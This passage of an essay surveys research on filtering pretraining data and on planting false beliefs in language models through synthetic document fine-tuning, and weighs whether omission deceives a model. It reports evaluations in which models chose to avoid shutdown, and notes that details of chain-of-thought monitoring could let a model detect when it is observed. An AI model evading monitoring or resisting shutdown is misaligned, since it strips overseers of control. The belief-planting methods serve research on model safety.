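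This result is a weakness for developers worried about misuse, because many models can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could find the same page without the model, so the model may add little. They also tried circuit breaking, a form of extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Circuit breaking stopped filtered models from using the abstracts, but no defence they tested held up when someone both retrained the model and supplied a text.

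A company that keeps its model on its own servers could use the same property. It could give vetted scientists the filtered model with a database of the missing material, and give everyone else the model alone. If the model had been trained on a decoy, the company would first have to make sure that it relied on the database over its training.

Filtering seems to work much better on facts than on habits. Earlier studies found that removing toxic text from the training corpus sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested a pair of small models from one of those studies and found that the filtered one was only slightly harder to retrain into harmful behaviour, and easier to push into it with examples in the prompt. They suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. Unlike a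 laboratory protocol, an insult can be put together from words the model has learned anywhere.

### Finer filters and larger models

A developer can filter individual tokens instead of discarding whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested this by trying to remove medicine while preserving the neighbouring subject of biology. A classifier judged each token in its context, because "virus" might belong to medicine or to computer security. Such a filter can remove a passing mention of salmonella from an article on hydroponic farming and keep the rest of the text.

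The study compared two ways of removing a token. The first lets the model read the medical words but doesn't train it to predict them. The second replaces the words with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. Across a range of settings, token filtering could damage the model's grasp of medical text as much as document filtering did, while harming its grasp of biology less.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared the computation each filtered model used with what an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model with placeholders, an unfiltered model would need less than one seven-thousandth as much computation. With document filtering, it would need about one thirtieth. Prediction improves slowly with computation, so a moderate difference in performance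 can correspond to a very large ratio of computation. But the filtered models still scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found a similar pattern outside ordinary language. A protein language model trains on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and learns to fill in hidden ones. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data. One test measured how closely a model's predictions about mutations matched the ranking in laboratory results, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. From the smallest size to the largest, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models but only 0.071 for the filtered ones. On other proteins, they rose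 by 0.232 and 0.231 respectively.

In both studies, the gap widened mainly because larger unfiltered models got much better at the subject while filtered ones fell behind. The ignorance was also fairly specific. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, a 650-million-parameter model got worse mostly on those families.

Permitted data can make up for some of what a filter removes. Maiwald and colleagues gave their largest filtered model further training on laboratory results for non-viral proteins alone, which closed 63 per cent of the gap between its performance on viral proteins and the unfiltered model's starting performance. Similarly, a model that knows a lot of general chemistry might narrow down the third step of compound K without having read about it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* raises the related worry that much more capable models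 could learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses. If so, the trend towards stronger effects in larger models could reverse beyond the sizes tested.

### Does slow relearning prove that the knowledge is missing?

Since a little retraining brings back knowledge that a model has merely learned to hide, slow relearning looks like evidence of ignorance.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. That was more than ten times as much retraining as safeguards added after training could withstand. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards, circuit breaking, which suggests that the model had still had the knowledge, but it taught the filtered models nothing new about the subject.

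Someone who already has the right text can overcome this resistance cheaply. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien's retraining runs would cost about 50 dollars in computing time, and they restored their own largest protein model for less than 80 dollars. O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be collecting good data, and note that the datasets and tests they used cost over 200,000 dollars to create. For proteins, most of the relevant data is already public. How long a model stays ignorant of a filtered subject therefore depends partly on how hard the missing material is to find elsewhere.

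Active suppression slows relearning further, especially in larger models. Glarou and Jaggi took one suppression step after every 50 ordinary training steps. The table compares how much medical text their models needed to match an unfiltered model, with and without suppression.

| Size of model (parameters) | Filtering alone (tokens) | Filtering and suppression (tokens) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
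| **113 million** | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| **521 million** | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| **1.03 billion** | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The ratio is impressive, but two million tokens is still a small amount of text. Predictions barely worsened on general text, worsened more on biology, and worsened most on medicine.

Suppression also differs from both ordinary ignorance and a planted falsehood. A suppressed model has learned to assign low probability to real medical text, whereas a filtered model has just had little training on it. The suppressed model gave correct answers to medical questions a much lower probability than the filtered model did. But it wasn't taught any particular falsehood, and lowering the probability of "cool slowly" doesn't by itself determine what the model will output instead.

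Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenge the reasoning behind all these measurements in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026). Different parameters can produce exactly the same behaviour, much as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both make 12. Two versions of a model that differ only in this way give identical answers and so contain the same knowledge, but retraining can change one much faster than the other.

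How quickly a model learns a subject in retraining does not reliably show whether it already knew the subject. Researchers demonstrated this on the Deep Ignorance models. In their original form, the unfiltered model needed 125 updates to reach 60 per cent on the retraining questions, and the strongly filtered one needed 150. When the researchers rewrote each model in an equivalent form, the unfiltered model needed 225 updates, although it had lost no knowledge, and the filtered model needed only 125.

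Rosati and colleagues also use a very simple model to show how a fact can vanish from behaviour without vanishing from the parameters. The model has one parameter, *θ*, which starts at 0 and is also its output. One training example has the value *Y*, either +1 or −1, and all the others have the value 0. Each update moves *θ* a fraction *η* of the way towards the current example. If *k* of the zero examples come after *Y*, the parameter ends up as:

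$$\theta = \eta(1-\eta)^{k}\,Y$$

With *η* = 0.1 and *k* = 50, *θ* is about 0.0005 or −0.0005. The output is so close to 0 that the model appears never to have been trained on *Y*, so on a behavioural definition of belief, it has no belief about *Y*. But someone who inspects the parameter closely enough can still read *Y* from its sign. A filter that kept *Y* out of training altogether would have left *θ* at exactly 0.

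Rosati and colleagues go further and suggest that filtering may do little or nothing to slow retraining once these equivalent forms are taken into account. That seems too strong a conclusion from an experiment with 293 updates per run and three repetitions, when O'Brien and colleagues retrained for up to 10,000 steps. In its faster form, the filtered model also reached only 54 per cent on questions outside the retraining set, against 60 per cent for the unfiltered one, though results varied a lot between runs. But the criticism shows that relearning speed is a poor test of ignorance. The better evidence of ignorance is that O'Brien and colleagues knew what they had left out, and that their models did badly on the subject before any retraining.

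### What does a filtered model say when someone asks?

The most direct evidence here comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. The researchers trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to hold conversations, then asked them the kind of medical questions people commonly type into search engines. Another language model graded the answers.

Token filtering made the answers much less relevant and coherent. They were also correct far less often, and the paper reports this drop as tenfold in one place and up to twentyfold in another. Document filtering had a milder effect. Answers to ordinary, non-medical requests hardly changed.

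Some of the bad answers were circular and didn't address the question. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria and then repeated the word "bacteria" over and over. Others were fluent but false, such as the claim that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. The paper doesn't list admitting ignorance among these patterns, which isn't surprising, because the researchers had trained the models to answer questions but not yet to decline medical ones.

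The repeated "bacteria" is harmless to a user because it is obviously broken, but the answer about dry lips could frighten someone. The grading doesn't show whether the model believes that answer. Belief requires consistency, and the grading covered relevance, coherence and correctness, not whether the model would name the same diseases if someone rephrased the question. The models were also tiny by current standards, and a larger one might admit ignorance more readily or invent more convincing answers.

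Developers can train a filtered model to decline questions about the missing subject. In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the models to refuse medical questions in one sentence and answer everything else normally, then tested them on new questions. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model that had read the medical words without learning to predict them refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

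The researchers think a model can recognise a subject it knows little about because it only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. They tested this by training a simple classifier on the models' internal activity. The classifier could separate medical from non-medical words almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the difference shrank as the models grew. But it struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease. A model trained without text about compound K might similarly learn to decline questions about K but be unable to tell K from a harmless related compound, so it would probably decline questions about both.

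A refusal such as "I can't help with that" doesn't show whether the model lacks the information or is withholding it. To be candid with the user, the developer would have to train the model to say that it doesn't know instead of refusing.

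## When does leaving something out deceive the model?

Suppose a developer removes every page on compound K from the training data to keep the recipe secret. If the model later says that it doesn't know K, it is right, and nobody has taught it anything false. Whether the filtering deceives the model still depends on what the filter leaves behind.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mahon mentions someone who hides a section of the newspaper so that another reader won't learn about an earthquake abroad. The reader ends up with no belief about the earthquake. If the same person took a page of letters about a new bridge and cut out only those from engineers who think it will collapse, the reader would see what looks like a full debate and conclude that engineers approve of the bridge. The person only removes material in both cases, but in the second the remaining letters give the reader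 a false belief.

### A hundred reports on one treatment

Suppose there are 100 reports on a medical treatment, 60 favourable and 40 unfavourable, and a filter removes 35 of the unfavourable ones. A reader who takes the remaining 65 at face value will find that 60 of them, or 92 per cent, are favourable.

The size of the error depends on how differently the filter treats the two sides. If it keeps a fraction $k_F$ of the favourable reports and $k_U$ of the unfavourable ones, then

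$$\frac{\text{favourable reports left}}{\text{unfavourable reports left}} = \frac{k_F}{k_U} \times \frac{\text{favourable reports at first}}{\text{unfavourable reports at first}}$$

Here $k_F$ is 1 and $k_U$ is 5/40, or one eighth, so the filter multiplies the ratio by eight, from 1.5 to 12. If it had removed 35 reports at random, about 39 of the remaining 65 would be favourable and 26 unfavourable. The reader would have less evidence but would still conclude that 60 per cent of the reports were favourable. If it had removed all 100, the reader would have no reports from which to calculate a misleading ratio.

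A reader who knows the removal rate can correct for the missing reports. If the filter kept one in eight unfavourable reports and five remain, the reader can multiply five by eight to get 40, and recover the true figure of 60 per cent. A reader who knows only that some unfavourable reports are missing can conclude that the true figure is below 92 per cent, but not how far below. Knowing the rate doesn't help if the filter removed every unfavourable report, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. The reader then needs to know how many were removed.

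By default, a language model probably takes its training text at face value. Training rewards it for predicting the text it receives and does not show it what someone removed. The earlier findings that models favour whichever claim appears more often also suggest this. A model trained on text about unfavourable trials going unpublished might be more sceptical, and one given the removal rate might correct for it, but only an experiment could show whether they would.

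### Three conditions

The philosopher Thomas Carson describes a case that resembles the treatment filter. A speaker believes a claim but knows of serious reasons to doubt it. He asserts the claim on a solemn occasion and leaves out those reasons, intending his listeners to think the evidence is strong and unambiguous. Carson says that withholding the counter-evidence is attempted deception. In *Lying and Deception*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mahon agrees that the speaker is attempting to deceive but thinks "withholding" is the wrong word, because the speaker is giving a false impression of the evidence. On both views, the claim itself can be true. Likewise, the treatment may work very well, and the model would still be wrong about how many reports support it.

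Carson also thinks silence can deceive when there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to speak. His example is a tax adviser who knows about a legitimate exemption and doesn't mention it, so her client wrongly concludes he can't save any more. Mahon replies that the client's expectation doesn't settle what the adviser intended. She may not have cared what he concluded.

American fraud law makes a similar distinction. According to *Fraud by Non-Disclosure*, a chapter in the legal database vLex, failing to disclose something generally isn't fraud unless there is a duty to disclose it. A partial disclosure that gives a false impression is one thing that creates such a duty, so a seller who tells a buyer only part of the facts about a subject may have to disclose the rest.

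These cases suggest a test for a curator, meaning whoever chooses the text a model trains on. Leaving something out of a corpus deceives the model if:

1. the model treats the remaining text as complete, or at least as representative;
2. it therefore comes to a false conclusion that the curator could have predicted; and
3. the curator intends that conclusion, or foresees it and accepts it.

A model meets the first condition if it answers as though the text it read were a fair sample, whether or not it has expectations in the way that a client does.

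The third condition is broader than the traditional definition of deception, which requires intent. Suppose a developer drops the 35 unfavourable reports because they all come from a website that charges for access. The developer knows the model will form a false belief as a result and does nothing about it. Under the traditional definition, it has misinformed the model without deceiving it. The broader condition seems better for a corpus, because a developer that foresees the error can usually add a correction with little effort, so calling the error a side effect is a weak excuse.

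### A poison and a massacre

Removing every passage on K normally passes this test. The model is left with no text on K that it could mistake for a representative sample, and few readers of general chemistry texts would expect them to mention such an obscure compound.

Leaving something out sometimes deceives the model by making the remaining text false. Suppose a handbook lists "all the known poisons in this family", and a filter deletes K from the list and closes the gap. The deletion makes the handbook's claim of completeness false, even though the filter added no words. The placeholders in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reduce this problem because they at least mark that something is missing.

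Political censorship is harder to classify. In *Position* (2026), Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment methods, which are meant to make AI systems behave as people intend, also give censors tools. They count filtering among these methods, citing a 2024 *Financial Times* article reporting that Chinese AI companies start by removing "problematic" information and building a list of keywords. They also describe Chinese chatbots that refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989 while promoting the Communist Party's positions on Taiwan. Those refusals don't show that the massacre was missing from the training data, since developers can also train a model to refuse to discuss what it knows.

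But suppose a developer did remove every mention of the massacre. This would remove a whole subject, as with K, but it could easily deceive the model. A model that had read thousands of pages on China in 1989 would have good reason to think it knew about the major events of that year. If asked whether the army had fired on protesters in Beijing, it might well answer no. Whether a gap misleads therefore depends on the surrounding text as well as on how thoroughly the filter removes the subject. The more prominent a fact would normally be, the more its absence looks like evidence that it isn't true.

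A model can also learn a false picture that its developer never wanted it to have. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models censored themselves when people wrote to them in Simplified Chinese. They attribute this to the Chinese training text, which the government has heavily shaped. The first two conditions may hold here, but the intention belongs to a government that had no part in training the model. A Western developer that didn't know about this hasn't deceived anyone, but one that knows and trains its next model on the same text without correcting for it has accepted the result.

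The test covers only deception, and censorship can be wrong without it. A government could announce that its models contain nothing about the massacre and train them to say so. Neither the models nor their users would have a false belief, but the users still couldn't get the information. Ball and Hackemann test for misuse by asking whether a use of these methods violates internationally recognised human rights, including access to information, or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of billions of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision. The announced censorship would violate the right of access to information. Removing the recipe for K is much easier to defend, because it protects people other than the developer.

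### What a model can know about itself

A model can also be missing facts about its own situation. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, including one on a corpus without most discussion of AI. Their filter flagged general writing about AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000, which together came to 9.30 per cent of the pretraining data.

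The researchers then described situations in which an AI could do what its developers wanted or something they wouldn't want, such as avoiding shutdown. On questions based on articles about AI safety, the unfiltered model chose the unwanted action 45 per cent of the time and the filtered model 31 per cent. On questions based on textbooks, the figures were 40 and 22 per cent. The questions offered only two options, and the researchers trained each model only once, so this is early evidence. It also concerns what a model predicts an AI assistant will do, which isn't the same as what it believes about AI.

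The part of the filter that targeted villains removed one side of a subject, much as the treatment filter did. It is harder to say whether this left a false picture, because there is no true figure, like the 60 per cent, to compare it with. Films about murderous computers are poor evidence of how real systems behave, so a corpus without them could be more accurate. But removing real reports of AI systems deceiving their users would make the systems look safer than they are.

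Adding text can skew a model's picture of AIs even more than filtering does. When Tice and colleagues left the corpus unfiltered and added synthetic documents about AIs making good choices, which made up about 1 per cent of the training tokens, unwanted choices on the article-based questions fell to 9 per cent. Adding favourable documents raises their share of the corpus, just as removing unfavourable ones does. A rule against one-sided filtering would therefore achieve little if it let a developer add large numbers of favourable documents instead.

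Tice and colleagues think filtering may still be needed for some text about AI. Their example is detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), because a model could use those details to work out when someone is observing it.

A developer might remove such text to keep the model from learning how the monitoring works and getting around it, or to make the model think that nobody reads its reasoning, so that it writes more openly. Only the second aim requires a false belief, because a model can know that someone may be reading without knowing how. The rest of the corpus could supply the false belief, since it contains plenty of private notes and diaries meant only for their writers.

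The developer could remove the same documents in both cases and add a sentence such as "Your developer may read your reasoning, and we have left out the details of how." A developer that only wants to protect its methods can include that sentence, because it doesn't reveal them. A developer that omits it because it would change the model's behavior is relying on the model's false belief.

Facts like these also weaken the argument that the model has no use for the missing information. The recipe for K matters mainly to people who want to make K, but whether someone is reading the model's reasoning bears on nearly everything the model does. So if a model has a claim to any information, it probably has one to this. Mahon argues that keeping a secret needs a justification even when it deceives nobody. If that holds between a developer and its model, the developer would need a good reason for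 this omission even if it produced no false belief.

### Does a curator cause ignorance or only allow it?

A filter can leave users worse off even if it deceives nobody. One example is the nurse who needs to know whether K could have formed in a warehouse. The developer might respond that it only let the model remain ignorant.

Philosophers distinguish doing harm from allowing it. Someone who holds a man's head under water does harm, while someone who sees him drowning and doesn't help allows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out Warren Quinn's view that doing harm is harder to justify because people have a stronger right against interference than to assistance. Otherwise, a person's body would be available to anyone who stood to gain more from it than that person would lose. James Rachels thinks the distinction itself doesn't matter morally. In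 his example, one man drowns his young cousin in the bath, and another, who planned to do the same, finds the boy already drowning and watches. Rachels sees no moral difference between the two. Quinn could agree that both are equally bad and still hold that killing someone takes a stronger justification than letting someone die.

Philippa Foot distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by looking at the sequence of events that leads to the harm. Someone does harm by starting the sequence or keeping it going, and allows harm by failing to stop it or by removing an obstacle that would have stopped it. A model starts training without any knowledge of K, so a developer that removes the pages on K is removing what would have ended the model's ignorance, which on Foot's view is allowing. Giving the model the belief that 92 per cent of reports are favourable counts as doing, because the developer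 starts that sequence by training the model on the reports it selected.

Removing an obstacle sometimes looks like doing harm rather than merely allowing it, though. In one of Jeff McMahan's cases, a firefighter puts a net under a man who has jumped from a burning building, and the man's enemy pulls it away. The enemy seems to have killed him. In another, a man learns that his accountant is about to give a tenth of the man's income to save people in a poor village, and he phones to stop the payment. He seems only to have let them die. McMahan explains the difference by arguing that withdrawing protection merely allows harm if the person who withdraws it also provided it, and it either wasn't working yet or needed more from them.

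On this account, a developer that filters out K before training has a good case that it is allowing ignorance. It provided the corpus, and the model hadn't yet learned anything from the pages on K. It doesn't matter that strangers wrote those pages, just as it doesn't matter whether the firefighter made the net. Erasing K from a trained model would be harder to describe as allowing ignorance, because the model would already have the knowledge and need nothing more from the developer to keep it.

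A drowning man would have drowned if nobody had been there, but we can't say what a model would have read without its developer, because there would be no model. The developer therefore can't excuse an omission by saying they let things take their course, since they chose what the model would read.

A developer's control over training doesn't turn every omission into something the developer does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes doing harm from guaranteeing it. If only one person can water a plant and she doesn't, she guarantees that it dies, but she still only lets it die. But control makes "I only let it happen" a weaker excuse. Parents who don't feed their child also only let the child starve, and we don't blame them less for that. A curator can sometimes truthfully say that it only allowed a model's ignorance, but it then has to explain why that was acceptable, because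 nobody else could have prevented it during training.

Developers may owe their models far less than parents owe their children, and what developers owe users is also unsettled. The philosopher Fiona Woollard argues that how the distinction between doing and allowing applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms that don't exist yet.

### Is filtering the innocent option?

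Filtering has a clear advantage over a decoy because it can withhold K without giving the model any false beliefs about it, whereas a decoy works only if the model gets K wrong. This advantage disappears if the model draws a false conclusion from K's absence, but a developer can reduce that risk by telling the model in general terms what is missing.

Defenders of filtering can rightly add that every corpus is a selection, so if leaving things out were deceptive in itself, no one could honestly train a model. Developers routinely discard duplicates, personal information, adult websites and badly written pages, and according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, most leading AI companies already do some filtering for safety. But this doesn't excuse every way of selecting. Unlike a filter that removes duplicates, the filter in the example discards reports because of their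 conclusion about the treatment. Developers can check for accidental skew by sampling what the filter discarded and comparing how often it removed reports on each side.

The defenders can also say that nobody has a right to every fact. Even if every secret needs a justification, as Mahon thinks, preventing a poisoning would easily justify withholding a poison recipe. The argument is weaker for facts that a user needs for a safe answer, or that a model needs to understand its own situation.

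The most serious objection to filtering is that a model can't look for information it doesn't know is missing. Ben can ask about the roof because he knows that buildings have roofs. A model in training can't ask anything or choose another book, and afterwards it has no reason to search for a compound it has never encountered. A decoy at least gives the model the name K and a claim it could check against other sources.

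Ignorance is easier to repair than a false belief, since a filtered model can use a page about K that someone pastes in. Even without K's name, a model with a search tool could look for poisons that form under certain conditions. But someone first has to realize that information is missing. Telling the model that its developer removed material on certain poisons largely solves this problem without revealing the recipe. The model can then tell the nurse that its knowledge is incomplete and that she should ask a toxicologist.

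The other objection is that filtering works equally well for censors. Ball and Hackemann consider the argument that jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, are a kind of insurance for people living under censorship, because they can bring out information that a model has learned to withhold. Filtering removes that insurance, since a prompt can't bring out what the model never learned. Developers worried about poison recipes like filtering for the same reason. No technical improvement will make it work on poison recipes but not on accounts of massacres.

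It doesn't follow that developers should stop filtering. Governments can censor AI without it, for instance by banning foreign models, and Ball and Hackemann themselves don't want alignment research to stop. They also note that filtering takes enormous computing resources and access to the whole training process, so few organisations can do it. That limits the number of possible censors, but it means those few decide what many people can learn from their models.

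Ball and Hackemann propose giving independent auditors access to developers' methods and data, and building tests that detect what a model suppresses even if its developer won't cooperate. Such scrutiny would expose a government that depends on secrecy, though it wouldn't stop one that censors openly. A government that removes information about a massacre has to hide the removal, because announcing it would tell people that the massacre happened, whereas a developer can disclose that it removed a recipe for poison without revealing the recipe.

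## How are false documents made, and does the model believe them?

A one-sided filter can skew what a model concludes from its corpus, but it can't teach the model a particular wrong detail, such as rapid heating in the third step of the recipe for compound K. To do that, a developer needs thousands of documents that treat the detail as true, because a model forgets much of what it learns from any single passage. Writing them by hand would be slow, but a language model can produce enough for one claim for less than $100.

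The main technique is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). In the Anthropic study *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) tried using it to overwrite dangerous knowledge, but they mostly tested it on harmless claims. One was that a baker should heat the oven to 450°F for a cake and use frozen butter, whereas the usual advice is 350°F and room-temperature butter.

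### From one claim to 40,000 documents

The researchers start with a description, called a universe context, of a world in which the claim is true. It runs several paragraphs. For the cake, it gives the wrong baking tips along with background and reasons that support them. The context also answers side questions in advance, such as whether a year on Earth would still be the same length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. Otherwise, the language model might give different answers in different documents.

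The researchers then draw a list of key facts from the context, such as the 450°F temperature. For each key fact, a language model does the following:

1. It lists kinds of document that might mention the fact, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers.
2. It turns each kind into specific ideas. A textbook might become a chapter on ovens for apprentice bakers.
3. It writes several documents for each idea.
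4. It criticises and rewrites each document, removing leftover placeholders such as "[Name here]" and any sentence that gives the true fact.

In the version that Slocum and colleagues used later in 2025, each document is about 500 tokens long. A set of 40,000 documents therefore contains about 20 million tokens, which cost them roughly 80 dollars to generate.

The model then trains on these documents as if they were more pretraining text, rather than practising answers to questions about cakes. Slocum and colleagues mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and put a short tag in front of every synthetic document. Without these precautions, the model tended to bring up the planted claim when asked about something else.

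### What makes the documents work?

Consistency between the documents matters more than how real they look. Slocum and colleagues took a poor set of documents, which were vague, contradicted the universe context in places and still contained placeholders. They had a language model revise the set in several ways, improving a different feature each time. Making the documents more consistent with the context, or having them support the claim more directly, strengthened the model's belief substantially. Making them more realistic or changing how credible their sources looked did much less.

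A mistake in the earlier study suggests the same thing. Wang and colleagues first reported that the rewriting step made a drastic difference. In June 2025 they added a correction explaining that a bug had kept the universe context from the model that wrote the first drafts, so some drafts were inconsistent. After they fixed the bug, rewriting brought only a modest improvement.

The variety of the documents also matters. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. A model trained on these paraphrases gave the false answer to a direct question about as often as one trained on varied documents, but it was much less likely to use the claim in a related task. Variety seems to help the model connect the claim to other things it knows.

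The model usually began to believe a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For plausible claims, the researchers could use far fewer different documents and repeat them, but this worked less well for implausible claims. One implausible claim was that human reviewers never read code that follows a comment telling them to ignore it. When the researchers cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 and kept the amount of training the same, the share of the model's answers that showed belief in this claim fell from 80 to 50 per cent.

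These results suggest that a developer planting a decoy for K would need to use the same wrong step, rapid heating, in every document, including those that mention the step only in passing. If it replaced a few hundred pages with a different wrong step on each, the model would probably not settle on any of them.

### Asking the model what it believes

Wang and colleagues worked mainly with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and repeated their tests on models from other companies. They measured belief in four ways, which differ in how strongly they prompt the model to reconsider.

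| Measure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| **Multiple-choice knowledge** | Answers a factual question with four options, one of which fits the planted claim |
| **Multiple-choice comparison** | Chooses between options that include the true version and the planted one |
| **Open question** | Answers freely, and another language model judges which version the answer fits |
| **Reasoned comparison** | Reads a full description of both versions and reasons about which is more likely to be true |

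The more plausible false claims included that the American president had announced a $5 billion AI project called Gateway (the real project was Stargate, at $500 billion) and that twelve nations were bidding to host the 2034 football World Cup (Saudi Arabia was the only bidder). The claims the researchers classed as egregiously false included the cake recipe, inverse-cube gravity, and the idea that the answer to a sum depends on where in the world someone works it out.

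The trained models accepted a wide range of these claims, but not the most egregious. The reasoned comparison was the hardest test, and scores on it fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. The measures can also give different results for the same claim. Haiku used the inverse cube law of gravity it had learned from the documents to solve a physics problem, but picked the inverse square law when it was shown both laws and asked which was real.

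Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models' new beliefs would persist. Telling a model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles lowered its score on the reasoned comparison only slightly. Asking in other languages or training the model further on mathematics also made little difference.

When the prompt contained the full description of the true version, the models mostly switched to the true option in the multiple-choice comparison, but their free answers and reasoned comparisons changed much less. So if someone gave the real page about K to a model with a decoy, the model might pick slow cooling from a list and still prescribe rapid heating when it wrote out the steps.

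### Does the belief go deeper than the answers?

Slocum and colleagues used their three tests of belief depth to compare SDF with two methods that need less compute. They planted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

The two methods that required fewer resources were prompting and direct weight editing. For prompting, a language model wrote 20 instructions meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept whichever worked best. Direct weight editing changes selected parameters so that the model completes "The optimal temperature for cake baking is" with 450°F instead of 350°F.

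The researchers tested whether a belief carried over to other subjects by giving the model tasks where the claim mattered but wasn't mentioned. For the false cake-baking temperature, they asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe heat safety in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast very hot ovens wear out. Prompted models and SDF models usually relied on the false temperature, while edited models mostly didn't. Editing often taught the model a single consequence of the claim and left the rest of its knowledge unchanged.

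Prompting and SDF gave different results when the researchers challenged the model. They asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the planted claim, and they had it debate a second model that spent four turns pointing out contradictions. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while SDF models held on to most claims and often tried to convince their opponent by citing details from the invented world.

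Giving a model more time to think didn't help it find the truth either. Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and told it to think critically and look for contradictions. Its belief in the claims hardly changed, even after 1,200 tokens of reasoning. In one example, the model noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still decided on 450°F. It rarely reversed a position it had leaned toward early in its reasoning. The researchers suspect that current training gives models little practice at questioning what they firmly believe.

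The remaining test looks inside the model. While a model processes a statement, it produces a long list of numbers at each stage, called activations. A truth probe is a simple formula that sorts statements into true and false using only those numbers. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, the researcher averages the activations *h* for a set of true statements, does the same for false ones, and subtracts:

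$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}}$$

The probe classifies a new statement as true if its activations lie far enough in the direction *w*. Wang and colleagues built theirs from 200 pairs of correct and incorrect Spanish translations. It correctly classified about 95 per cent of simple statements about cities and numbers, but it tended to label the false version of the planted claims true and the true version false.

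Slocum and colleagues got similar results with their own probes, except on the most egregious claims. But the probes also classified claims as true when they were only stated in the prompt, and the prompted models were the ones that gave up their claims under pressure. An ordinary probe can evidently classify a claim as true even when the model doesn't hold it firmly.

They therefore tried a stricter version. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and also used 20 facts it had already learned. For each of these 60 subjects, they trained a probe to separate true from false on the other 59, then tested it on the one left out. The probes detected most of the planted falsehoods. They missed only the most plausible ones, which were all the invented events set after the model's original training data ended and three of the five set just before.

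### Which false claims take hold?

Plausibility made a difference in nearly every SDF test that Slocum and colleagues ran.

| Kind of claim | Example | Does the model use it in related tasks? | Does it miss the error when asked to find it? | Can a strict probe tell it from real knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Invented event after the training data ended** | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Usually | Usually | No |
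| **Invented event before it ended** | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Usually | Usually | In two of five cases |
| **Subtle technical falsehood** | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| **Egregious falsehood** | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often | Often not | Yes |

The top row slightly overstates how well the technique works. The researchers had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so even an untrained model tended to find the false version more likely. In their summary of the paper, Slocum and colleagues mention another subtle claim, that children dream in black and white, which a model can accept without giving up much else it believes.

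The four categories are rough, and the model's own probabilities are a better predictor of how well SDF will work. Before any training, the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions about each claim. On most measures, this accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between claims in how well SDF worked (r² near 0.6). The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were a much weaker predictor.

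For compound K, this makes the decoy easier to plant than the denial if the denial conflicts with the other chemistry the model has learned. If nothing in the textbooks suggests that such a compound is possible, the denial could be as easy to plant as the decoy.

Slocum and colleagues were usually trying to override something the model had already learned, whereas a developer that replaces every page on K before training starts has no earlier belief about K to overcome. The experiments may therefore underestimate how firmly a model would believe a decoy. They are less informative about the denial, because the chemistry that contradicts it stays in the corpus.

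### Planting a claim through the prompt

SDF requires a separate round of training for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe whatever claim appeared in a marked place in its prompt. They wrote about 10,000 false claims across 31 fields, generated documents for each, and trained Qwen3-8B on those documents, each with its matching claim at the top. Then they tested the model with claims that were not in its training data, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas.

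A model counted as believing a claim only if it acted on the claim and didn't mention the prompt as its source. The original model did this on 9 per cent of simple questions, compared with 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. When a question required reasoning from the claim, such as estimating how far Canada's capital is above sea level, the trained model did almost as well as one that had gone through SDF for that claim alone. The exception was invented events from after its original training data, for which it tended to mention the prompt as its source.

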